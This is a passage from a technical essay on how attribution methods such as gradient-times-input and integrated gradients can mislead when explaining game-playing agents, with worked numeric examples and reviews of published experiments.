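On plain black images the correlations were 0.751 for VGG16 and 0.987 for ResNet-152, so the layer wasn't using skies and floors to predict position. Islam and colleagues concluded that zero padding is the main source of the position information. But they removed the padding from a network trained with it, which may have disturbed its features in other ways. The correlation without padding, 0.381, is also still well above the 0.012 for the photograph alone.

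A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), goes further and states that a network cannot encode position without padding, but Kayhan and van Gemert's analysis contradicts this. Without padding, a filter three pixels wide fits on a five-column screen in only three places, so it covers the columns 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times. Pixels near the edge therefore meet only some of the filter's weights, which a network can exploit to encode position. By their count, unpadded convolution is the variant that most allows this. This applies to the 2013 DQN, which is consistent with no padding. If it has none, its first layer covers a corner pixel with one filter position and an interior pixel with four.

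These experiments show that position can affect the output without a coordinate input, though none of them involved a game-playing policy. An auditor therefore can't conclude that position had no effect just because the coordinate input's attribution is zero.

### Attention queries with a content part and a position part

Some agents keep content and position apart further inside the network. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built one for Atari that looks at the screen through attention, a step that assigns weights to locations and averages their contents. It works as follows:

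1. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has 8 numbers called keys and 120 called values.
2. The program appends 64 fixed numbers to each cell's keys and values. They encode the cell's location through waves of different frequencies across the screen.
3. A second recurrent network issues four queries of 72 numbers each, 8 to match the content keys and 64 to match the location numbers. The queries depend on what the agent has seen so far and not on the current frame.
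4. For each query, the program multiplies the 72 numbers by the corresponding numbers in a cell, adds the products and applies a softmax across cells. This gives attention weights that sum to 1.
5. The weighted average of the values, location numbers included, goes to the second recurrent network, which produces the action and the value estimate.

Mott and colleagues compare "what" with "where" by splitting the sum in step 4. The first 8 products give the "what" part and the other 64 give the "where" part. They subtract the "where" part from the "what" part, limit the difference to between −2.303 and 2.303 (2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, or a tenfold difference in weight), and multiply it by the cell's attention weight. For example, a cell with a "what" part of 3, a "where" part of 1 and an attention weight of 0.6 gets a result of 1.2. They colour positive results red, for content,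 and negative results blue.

The two parts are gradient-times-input scores. The sum in step 4 is linear and has no bias, so each product is the score of one of the cell's numbers, and the scores add up exactly to that sum. But they explain only where the attention goes, and the policy does more computation before it chooses an action.

In the racing game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon using both content and position, then relied more on content once it was tracking a car. Another relied mostly on position and stayed on the road just ahead of the player, where approaching cars would cross it. A third followed the player's car and the score, mostly by content.

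This measure has the same weakness as maps of action logits, because softmax ignores a constant added to every entry. If one key were 1 in every cell and the query gave it a weight of 5, the "what" part would rise by 5 everywhere and the map would turn red, but the attention would not change. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before computing the measure would remove this effect.

The "what" part may also contain position. Unpadded convolutions of the sizes Mott and colleagues list would turn an Atari frame into a 24 by 18 grid, so the 27 by 20 grid implies padding. They acknowledged that the convolutional layers might supply some absolute position but expected this to be limited, a year before the padding experiments came out. Each output of the two convolutions depends on a region only about 20 pixels across, but the recurrent layer passes information between neighbouring cells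 at every step, so a signal from the border could reach the middle of the grid within about ten steps.

Mott and colleagues also tested the agent by inserting a fish into Seaquest that came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent moved towards the fish and fired, and when the fish didn't disappear, it turned back and fired again. It had evidently learned more than a fixed schedule of where enemies appear.

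### An agent whose controller receives only positions

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) describes an agent whose controller receives the positions of image patches but none of their colours or shapes. The agent cuts a 96-by-96 colour frame into 529 overlapping patches, scores each patch's importance by self-attention, and keeps the ten highest. It passes only the row and column of each chosen patch's centre, scaled from 0 to 1, to a controller with 16 recurrent units, which therefore receives 20 numbers. The agent averaged 914 points in a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900.

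Gradients run from the action back to the 20 coordinates but no further. Suppose the agent kept two patches instead of ten, and the top three had importances of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.69 and sat at columns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The controller would receive 0.1 and 0.2. Brightening the third patch slightly would not change the controller's input until the patch's importance passed 0.70, when the second number would jump from 0.2 to 0.8, so the slope is zero on either side of the jump. Tang and colleagues describe the sorting and pruning as "not gradient friendly" and trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the final scores of many variants.

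A gradient-times-input map of this agent's pixels would be blank on almost every frame, because gradients reach the position but not the content. The reverse was true in the differentiable console, where they reached a sprite's colour but not its column. The content still affects what the agent does, because it decides which positions the controller receives. When Tang and colleagues painted a fake second lane next to the road, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with internet videos, it stopped at a cat in the footage.

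The 20 coordinate scores also need to be interpreted with care. Coordinates are measured from the top left corner, so patches near that corner score lower than distant ones if the controller's slopes are similar. In a Doom game about dodging fireballs, the agent often selected patches on the status panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used them as fixed points for estimating its distance from the fireballs. Such a patch could have a large score even if it contains nothing the agent needs to dodge, and its coordinates would hardly change from frame to frame.

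### Shares for whole groups of inputs

One can add up the scores for each kind of input and report that a decision was, for instance, 70% picture and 30% position. *MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023) did this for simulated household robots with three groups of inputs: the camera picture, a written instruction and the previous action. It applied gradient-times-input at the layer where the network combines the three, using the probability of the most likely action as the output. The product suits this purpose better than the gradient alone because picture features and word features can have very different scales, and a change of units cancels in the product, as with the stretched axis.

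Each group's feature scores need to be pooled into one number. Suppose the picture has 100 features that each score 0.1 and position has one feature that scores 1.

| Pooling method | Picture | Position | Position's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute scores (L1) | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Square root of the sum of squares (L2) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Largest absolute score (L∞) | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
| L1 divided by group size | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
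| L2 divided by group size | 0.01 | 1 | 99% |

Jain and colleagues chose L2, which gives little weight to the many scores near zero. They did not divide by group size because they wanted the number of features a designer gives each kind of input to affect the result. But duplicating a feature can also change the L2 total, even when the policy's output stays the same. Suppose a position feature that scores 1 is replaced with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original weight. Each copy scores 0.01, so the L2 total falls from 1 to 0.1 and position's share falls from 50% to 9%. In an appendix, they accept that a fair comparison between policies with features of different sizes would need some rescaling.

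All five methods also discard signs, so a group can have a large share even if its scores cancel.

Jain and colleagues compared four policies on ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in simulated rooms. After training, ET relied heavily on the picture by this measure, MOCA relied slightly more on language, and the other two were fairly balanced but relied more on the picture. Before training, with random weights, the previous action already had most of the share in MOCA and in the baseline policy, so a share above half can come from the architecture alone. Jain and colleagues observed that the better-performing policies started out more balanced, but the four policies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that this is why they perform better.

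They computed the shares on expert demonstrations because the policies themselves often got stuck, for example facing a wall. The shares therefore apply to situations that a competent robot would reach and may not hold where the policies fail.

The picture's share also does not separate content from position. Three of the four policies, including ET and MOCA, take their picture features from pretrained ResNets, the network family from which Islam and colleagues recovered position most easily. ET's large picture share could reflect what the camera shows, where it appears in the view, or both.

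## Errors that come from multiplying by the pixel value

Multiplying a policy's gradient by the pixel values can make the map misleading, even when the gradient is correct. Any pixel stored as zero gets a score of zero, and which pixels those are depends on how the programmer chose to store brightness. The multiplication also copies the game picture into every map, whatever the network has learned.

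### A gap in the wall

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall near the top of the screen. Once the wall has a hole in it, the ball can get behind the wall and hit many bricks before it comes back down, so a good policy should respond to holes. A hole is black like the background, so if the program stores black as zero, every pixel in the hole gets a score of zero.

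Suppose a row of five bricks, each of brightness 1, has lost its third brick, which leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). One policy's logit for moving under that column is a gap detector:

f = ReLU(x₂ + x₄ − 2x₃ − 1)

It is 1 when the third brick is missing and 0 when the brick is there. Another policy's logit depends only on the two neighbouring bricks:

g = ReLU(x₂ + x₄ − 1)

The slope at each of the two bricks beside the gap is 1 for both policies, and both have the map (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which credits those bricks. A viewer would probably conclude that the agent is aiming at them, and could not tell from the map that the first policy depends on the missing brick. The viewer could see this from the raw gradient, because the slope at the gap is −2 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

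A black enemy or a black pit also gets zero attribution. Integrated gradients with a black screen as the baseline has the same problem, because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from black.

### One layer for each kind of object

Some agents receive no picture at all. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents on a version of Pac-Man in which the maze is a grid of 20 by 11 tiles with six layers, one for each kind of game element. A tile in the ghost layer holds 1 if a ghost is there and 0 if not. With two frames, the agent receives 2,640 numbers, most of them zeros. (The paper's appendix words it the other way round, with 0 for existence, apparently by a slip. Under that encoding, the product would score every tile except the ones with a ghost.)

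In this encoding, zero means "not here", and the absence of something is often a good reason to act. Suppose the logit for going west is

f = 2 · food − 3 · ghost + 1

where both inputs describe the next tile to the west. If that tile has food and no ghost, the output is 3, the food scores 2 and the ghost input scores 0. If a ghost arrives, the output drops to 0 and the ghost input scores −3. The map can therefore explain why Pac-Man avoided a ghost, but not that he went west because the way was clear.

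At an occupied tile, the negative of the slope estimates how the output would change if the object disappeared. At an empty tile, the slope estimates how the output would change if an object appeared. Multiplying by the input keeps the slopes at occupied tiles and sets those at empty tiles to zero.

Chen and colleagues ran integrated gradients, not gradient-times-input, from an all-zero baseline, which they call "not semantically meaningful". Setting all six layers to zero produces a game with nothing in it, not even Pac-Man, whereas an all-zero photograph is a black image.

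Chen and colleagues also compared five attribution methods by using the scores to guess the agent's move. Each food tile within a certain distance of Pac-Man counted as a vote for the action to which it contributed most, and the action with the most votes was the guess. Changing one input at a time and rerunning the network usually gave the best guesses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the gradient methods did worse because they average over inputs that never occur in the game. The comparison is only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because it relies on the assumption that an agent's move follows from the food near it. Rerunning the network can also miss the effect of absences. If the replacement value is zero, an empty tile doesn't change and still scores zero, so an auditor has to put a ghost in the tile to score the absence of one.

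### The same picture on a different scale

One program may store a pixel's brightness as x, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, while another stores it as y = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. If a policy sees only this pixel and outputs 2x in the first program, it must output y + 1 in the second to play identically.

| Pixel | Output | Value, 0 to 1 | Score | Value, −1 to 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
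| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Mid-grey | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the first scale, black pixels get zero attribution. With the second, mid-grey pixels get zero attribution and black pixels count against the action. As with the coordinate axis, the error comes from moving the zero point, not from stretching the scale.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this on a trained network in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They used MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, white on black. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 units and took pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first-layer biases, with no further training. If a first-layer unit computes w · x + b and every input shifts by m, changing the bias to b − w · m cancels the shift exactly.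 The later layers are the same, so both networks gave the same output for every digit and classified 98.3% correctly.

The gradients were identical too, because they depend on the weights and on which units are active. But the gradient-times-input maps differed because white is zero on the shifted scale, so the strokes of the digit get zero attribution and only the black background can get a nonzero value.

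Integrated gradients had the same fault with an all-zero baseline. It passed the test when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts with the picture. Kindermans and colleagues then made this version fail too by adding a checkerboard, rather than a single number, to every picture. The darkest value is the same for the whole screen, so it can't cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

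The shift can even put a chosen image into the map. Raising the value of a pixel with slope 0.5 from 0.2 to 0.4, and adjusting the biases to match, raises its score from 0.1 to 0.2. Kindermans and colleagues did this for a whole digit, with a hand-drawn cat as the target. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The map still showed a cat, and the network's predictions did not change.

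Nobody is likely to shift a game agent's inputs just to distort its attribution maps, but subtracting the average frame from every observation is ordinary preprocessing, and it also shifts each pixel by a different amount. I don't think the experiment proves that multiplying by the input is wrong. Each map correctly measures contributions relative to an input of zero, which means black for one network and white for the other. The problem is that the baseline changes without anyone having chosen it. An auditor can avoid this by defining the baseline as a screen, such as a black frame, and preprocessing it the same way as the game's frames. Any shift, including the checkerboard, then applies to both and cancels.

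The test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it as a metric. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) rewrites a network's parameters without changing its function, then checks whether conclusions drawn from the parameter gradients still hold. It describes the test as the input-side counterpart of this audit.

### Outlines that survive a random network

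Because the score multiplies the slope by the pixel value, a bright object can outscore a dim one that has a steeper slope. Across a whole frame, the map therefore takes on the shapes in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how strong this effect is by erasing what networks had learned and checking whether their maps changed.

In their main test, they replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same picture. They then did the same to the next layer down, and continued until nothing learned was left. The largest network was Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps. Smaller networks classified MNIST digits and pictures of clothes. They compared the maps before and after with four measures:

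- the rank correlation of the absolute scores, which compares the order of the pixels by size of score
- the rank correlation of the signed scores, which orders the pixels from most negative to most positive
- SSIM, an index of how similar two pictures are in local structure
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in the two maps

The plain gradient passed because its maps changed when the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, failed because it gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Gradient-times-input had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after several steps of randomisation, and SSIM, the edge measure and the absolute rank correlation all reflected this similarity. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers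 were randomised.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, yet its gradient-times-input maps still clearly showed the digit. They warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reported the same problem with a digit 3, and removed the outline by making the possible labels compete for each pixel.

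A picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture. Adebayo and colleagues kept the input, replaced the gradient with random vectors, and found that the structure of the input dominated the result, especially in pictures with many zeros. On a Breakout frame, the map for a random policy would show a speckled ball, paddle and bricks on a black background. The map would look convincing because a competent player should watch these objects.

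### The dispute over signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to an earlier version of the argument because shared black pixels inflate the absolute rank correlation. In a small example, an image has three black pixels followed by two white ones. A trained network has slopes of 2 and −1 at the white pixels, and a random one has slopes of −1 and 3.

| | Trained network | Random network | Rank correlation |
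|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | (0, 0, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 3) | 0.875 |
| Absolute scores, white pixels only | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | −1 |
| Signed scores | (0, 0, 0, 2, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1, 3) | −1 |

The maps for the two networks differ as much as they can on the non-black pixels, but the absolute correlation is still 0.875 because both maps rank the black pixels last.

About 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black. Sundararajan and Taly found that two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 when they share zeros in only half of their positions. They then repeated the randomisation test with integrated gradients on 50 digits. The signed correlation dropped to 0. When they used absolute values but counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Multiplying a digit by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424,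 so the remaining correlation comes from the input factor. Their experiment didn't include gradient-times-input, but the correlations for that method matched those for integrated gradients on one of the MNIST networks in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients on Inception with and without multiplying by the input. SSIM after randomisation was almost half as high without the multiplication. They recommend that users compare both versions of a map. For gradient-times-input, the program has already computed the gradient, so this comparison needs no extra computation.

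The test's result also depends on the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that when a picture has a single centred object, a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps prove little. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into pictures where only one of the two determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant photograph, while the random network's highlighted both. Even guided backpropagation passed, though they tested only that method and the plain gradient. A game screen with a ball, a paddle and a score display is more like their pairs than like a single digit. For a policy, it is useful to know which of several objects the map highlights most, and one recognisable outline can't show that.

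*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the test can favour noisy maps, an objection that also weakens the defence of the product. A map of pure noise changes completely each time it is recomputed, so it gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and the noise carries over to the product. A near-zero signed correlation could therefore mean that the map depends on the learned weights, or just that it is noisy.

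Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with another standard by replacing the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measuring how far the networks' predictions fell. Guided backpropagation, which does badly under randomisation, clearly beat the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients on this measure. They also proved that parts of the picture that strongly activate the lower layers are likely to keep contributing strongly after the layers above are randomised, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. They accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not as a way to rank methods.

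Papers from 2026 mostly follow this advice. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the test as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings. Whether to keep the signs is still unsettled in practice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses absolute scores, on the grounds that the original and randomised maps may follow different sign conventions, but Sundararajan and Taly blamed this choice for the original result. For a policy, the sign shows whether an object counted for or against the move, so I would keep it.

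An auditor who runs the test on a game agent can allow for most of these objections by comparing signed scores, leaving out pixels that are zero in the frame, and including a control map made from the frame and random numbers. If the trained policy's map gives no more information about the objects than the control map does, the outlines come from the frame.

### When the product is the right calculation

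One argument for gradient-times-input is that a change in the input's units cancels in the product, so every score for a logit is in logits. Scores for a ball and for a coordinate can therefore be compared on the same scale. In networks where completeness holds, the scores also add up to the output.

A zero baseline is also a good choice when zero means something is absent. On a black background, setting the ball's pixels to zero removes the ball, so its total score estimates how much the logit would fall without it. The same holds for one ghost in the Pac-Man layers. But if the background is grey, setting the ball to zero leaves a black patch. Suppose the ball has brightness 0.6, the background has brightness 0.5 and the slope is 4 everywhere. Each ball pixel scores 2.4, but replacing it with background lowers the logit by only 0.4. Every empty background pixel also scores 2.

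The best recent evidence for gradient-times-input comes from weather forecasting. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) applied it to a forecasting network whose inputs are normalised so that zero is each variable's average over the training data. They randomised all the weights with five different seeds and tested 50 random predictions and the 50 with the largest errors. Gradient-times-input was about as sensitive to the learned weights as integrated gradients. They also replaced inputs with their averages, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much the forecast changed. Gradient-times-input did well on this test too. As a control, they ranked the inputs by magnitude alone, to check whether large inputs scored high only because they were large.

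This deletion test replaces inputs with the value that the product uses as its baseline, so it somewhat favours the product. But average values are a reasonable baseline for weather, where zero degrees or zero pressure would mean nothing useful. This suggests that much of the trouble on images comes from a poorly chosen zero rather than from multiplication itself.

An auditor can pick a baseline frame x′ and multiply each slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′, as with the reference column earlier. The following maps show the row of bricks with a gap under three baselines. One of these, the "average wall", assumes each brick was present in 70% of the training frames.

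| Baseline | Map of the gap detector | Map of the policy that ignores the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black screen | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Complete wall | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Average wall | (0, 0.3, 1.4, 0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) |

With a complete wall as the baseline, the gap receives all the attribution under the first policy and none under the second. Its score of 2 there is too high, since filling the gap lowers the detector's output only from 1 to 0, but the location is correct. The intact bricks now score zero because they match the baseline. No single baseline can show the contributions of both the bricks and the gap, so an auditor who cares about both needs two maps.

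The gradient alone works better for studying the effect of something that could appear where nothing is now, such as a ghost in an empty corridor. It also avoids the constant-shift problem and doesn't favour bright objects. But it depends on the input's units. Storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes pixels look negligible beside a coordinate whose scale hasn't changed.

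## Errors that come from the gradient, and what integrated gradients repair

The other factor in the score, the slope, measures only how the output responds to a slight change in an input. If the output has stopped responding to small changes, an input that drives the agent's choice can get a score of zero. The slope can also change abruptly from one frame to the next.

### Two enemies, either of which is enough

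Suppose an agent flees when it sees an enemy, and a second enemy makes no difference. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the two enemies, and let the logit for fleeing be

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

| Brightness of each enemy | Output | Slope for each | Score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With both enemies at full brightness, dimming either one slightly leaves the sum above 1, so both slopes are zero. The map is blank, even though the agent flees only because of the enemies. This is called saturation. Explaining the logit instead of the action's probability helps when gradients fade because the policy is nearly certain, but it doesn't help here because the logit itself is flat.

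A ReLU network can compute 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the rectifier is off, and the whole output comes from the output bias of 1. The scores therefore sum to 0 while the logit is 1, so comparing the two exposes the problem.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient-times-input gives x a score of zero. This violates the paper's proposed sensitivity requirement, under which a feature must get a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline (here x = 0) only in that feature and the output differs too.

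In the one-input case, setting x to zero and rerunning the network would reveal the effect. With two enemies, the output stays at 1 unless both are deleted, so an auditor who removes objects one at a time would also conclude that neither matters.

### Neighbouring frames with different slopes

A ReLU network is linear as long as the same rectifiers stay on, and its slopes jump when one switches. Take a single pixel of brightness x and the output

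f = ReLU(10x − 5) − ReLU(20x − 11)

At x = 0.54 the logit is 0.4, the slope is 10 and the score is 5.4. At x = 0.56 the logit is still 0.4, but the second rectifier is now on, so the slope is −10 and the score is −5.6. A change in x too small to see has switched the score from indicating strong evidence for an action to indicating strong evidence against it.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly a deep network's slope changes as its input changes. They built randomly initialised networks with one input, one output and 200 rectifiers per hidden layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

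They also proved how fast the similarity disappears with depth. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every rectifier on it is on. Assume that half of the rectifiers in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. A path through L layers is then active for one input with probability 1/2ᴸ and for both with probability 1/4ᴸ. The correlation between the gradients is the ratio of these probabilities, 1/2ᴸ, which is 1/8 for three layers and about 1 in 17 million for 24.

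Gradients shatter less in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. The correlation between gradients falls as (3/4)ᴸ in a network of L layers, reaching about 0.001 at 24 layers. Batch normalisation and a reduced weight on each layer's contribution make it fall much more slowly, and Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer network with both.

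These figures probably overstate the problem for a game agent. The proof covers only random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. Successive frames also share most of their pixels, so they should activate more of the same rectifiers than the coin-flip assumption implies. An auditor can check by computing the map on several successive frames and seeing whether the signs stay the same.

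### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al., 2017) adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. In the one-pixel example, noise spread evenly over ±0.05 gives an average slope of 1 at x = 0.54 and −2 at x = 0.56. The slope still changes sign, but the jump between the two points shrinks from 20 to 3.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the frame. This average equals the gradient of the average output, so SmoothGrad describes a smoothed version of the policy rather than the policy itself. It helps little with saturation unless the noise is large. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 100 noisy copies with a variance of 0.1. For the two bright enemies, noise of that size takes the sum below 1 only about 1.3% of the time, so the expected slope is 0.013. The noise also changes the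 brightness of pixels without moving any object. Multiplying the smoothed gradient by the frame still gives every black pixel a score of zero.

*Playing the network backward* smooths the backward pass instead. One of its options replaces each rectifier's on-off switch with a probability that rises gradually with the rectifier's input. In the two-enemy network, the rectifier receives −1, so a switch with a spread of 1 would let through 0.159 of the signal and give each enemy a score of 0.159. The map would no longer be blank, but it would depend on the chosen spread.

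### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to repair saturation. The method draws a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the difference:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a black baseline, the two enemies brighten together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the frame at stage α is (α, α). Each slope is 1 for the first half of the path, while 2α is below 1, and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 0.5, so each enemy scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1, the difference between the output with both enemies and the output on a black screen.

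A program approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With ten steps at α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, only the first four have a slope of 1, because software normally gives a rectifier a slope of 0 at exactly zero, which is where it sits at α = 0.5. Each enemy then scores 0.4, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 steps the total is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is inaccurate. At 20 to 300 steps per frame, 10,000 frames of play require 200,000 to 3 million gradient computations, compared with 10,000 for gradient-times-input.

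"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. But a game agent may strongly prefer some action on a black screen, because training never taught it to be indifferent there. In that case, the scores explain only how its preference on the actual frame differs from its preference on the black screen.

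Part of the appeal of integrated gradients was the claim that it is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with four sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. Such results help only if the requirements are the right ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeps only linearity, the rule that the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their attributions.

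### Either, both, or half each

Gradient-times-input scores also add up to the wrong total when inputs are multiplied together. Suppose an agent heads for a door only if it has a key, and the logit is x₁ · x₂, where x₁ is the brightness of the key icon and x₂ is the brightness of the door. At (1, 1), each input scores 1, so the scores total twice the output, as with brightness and column number earlier. For a product of three inputs, the total would be three times the output. Integrated gradients gives the key and the door 0.5 each, because the slope for each is the other's brightness, which averages one half along the path.

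A ReLU network can produce a similar double count without any multiplication. The table compares three rules for combining two objects, each of which outputs 1 when both are present. The last two columns show how far the output falls when someone deletes objects and reruns the network.

| Rule | Formula | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | Fall without one | Fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
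| Either is enough | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The integrated gradients scores always sum to the correct total, but the method gives the same map for all three rules. In every row, the gradient-times-input scores match the effect of deleting one object, but only because no rectifier switches here while that object fades out. The match fails in the one-input saturation example.

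A score of zero for each enemy correctly indicates that the agent would still flee if that one enemy were gone, but it wrongly suggests that the agent isn't fleeing because of the enemies. Integrated gradients is better for judging whether the enemies are the reason the agent flees, but it can't show whether the agent would still flee if one of them were removed.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions between inputs, and that two methods can divide credit differently without either being clearly wrong. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁, the smaller input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, credits half to each input.

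One way around the problem is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for group scores. If the two enemies form one group, deleting it lowers the output by 1 under every rule in the table. In a game, the auditor could group the pixels by object and then try combinations of objects.

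### Frames the policy never saw

In a frame halfway along the path, everything is at half brightness, including the walls and the score display. No such frame occurs in the game, so training did not shape the policy's output there, yet integrated gradients depends on that output.

Suppose two pixels are always either black or white during play, and the policy computes

f = x₁ + 6 · x₁ · (1 − x₁) · x₂

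The second term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so on every frame of the real game the output is x₁ and the second pixel has no effect. But along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the second term rises and then falls, which moves credit from the first pixel to the second. Integrated gradients gives 0 to the first pixel and 1 to the second, the reverse of the correct attribution. Gradient-times-input also gets the first pixel wrong, giving it −5 because the slope at x₁ = 1 also reflects grey values that never occur. Switching each pixel to black and rerunning the network gives the right answer, a fall of 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second.

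*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows a related failure in SHAP, a popular attribution method. SHAP replaces inputs with values from other examples and averages the change in output over many combinations. The paper constructs functions that clearly depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero on every example in the data. The combinations include inputs that never occur, and the function's values on those inputs can cancel the feature's real effect.

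Their remedy is to shuffle each feature independently across the dataset and compute SHAP values on the shuffled examples. If a feature's SHAP values are zero on these examples too, a user can safely discard it. This is simple for tabular data, but for a game it would mean drawing every pixel from a different frame. The result would mostly be static, so a pixel could get a nonzero SHAP value only because of how the policy reacts to static.

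### Fading an object does not move it

Integrated gradients still does not show how the policy's output depends on the sprite's position. Along the path from a black screen to the actual frame, the sprite gets brighter but stays in the same column. If the frame contains only a one-pixel sprite in column 3, the sprite's score is the output for that frame minus the output for a black one. Any two policies with the same outputs for those two frames therefore get the same map, even if their outputs differ when the sprite is in column 4. The rising, flat and falling policies from earlier all still get the map (0, 0, 2, 0, 0).

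The baseline could instead be a frame with the sprite in column 2. For the rising policy, with weights (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), the scores are −1 in column 2 and 2 in column 3. Their total of 1 is the effect of moving the sprite one column to the right, but the auditor can get that number by running the policy on both frames and subtracting the outputs. The path still contains no movement, because it fades one sprite out while fading another in, so the halfway frame shows two grey sprites.

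A path that slides the sprite would need a program to draw it at each position in between. The total attribution would also equal the difference in output between the two ends, but the path could show where the output changed along the way, such as whether the agent's preference shifted gradually or flipped as the sprite passed the paddle.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

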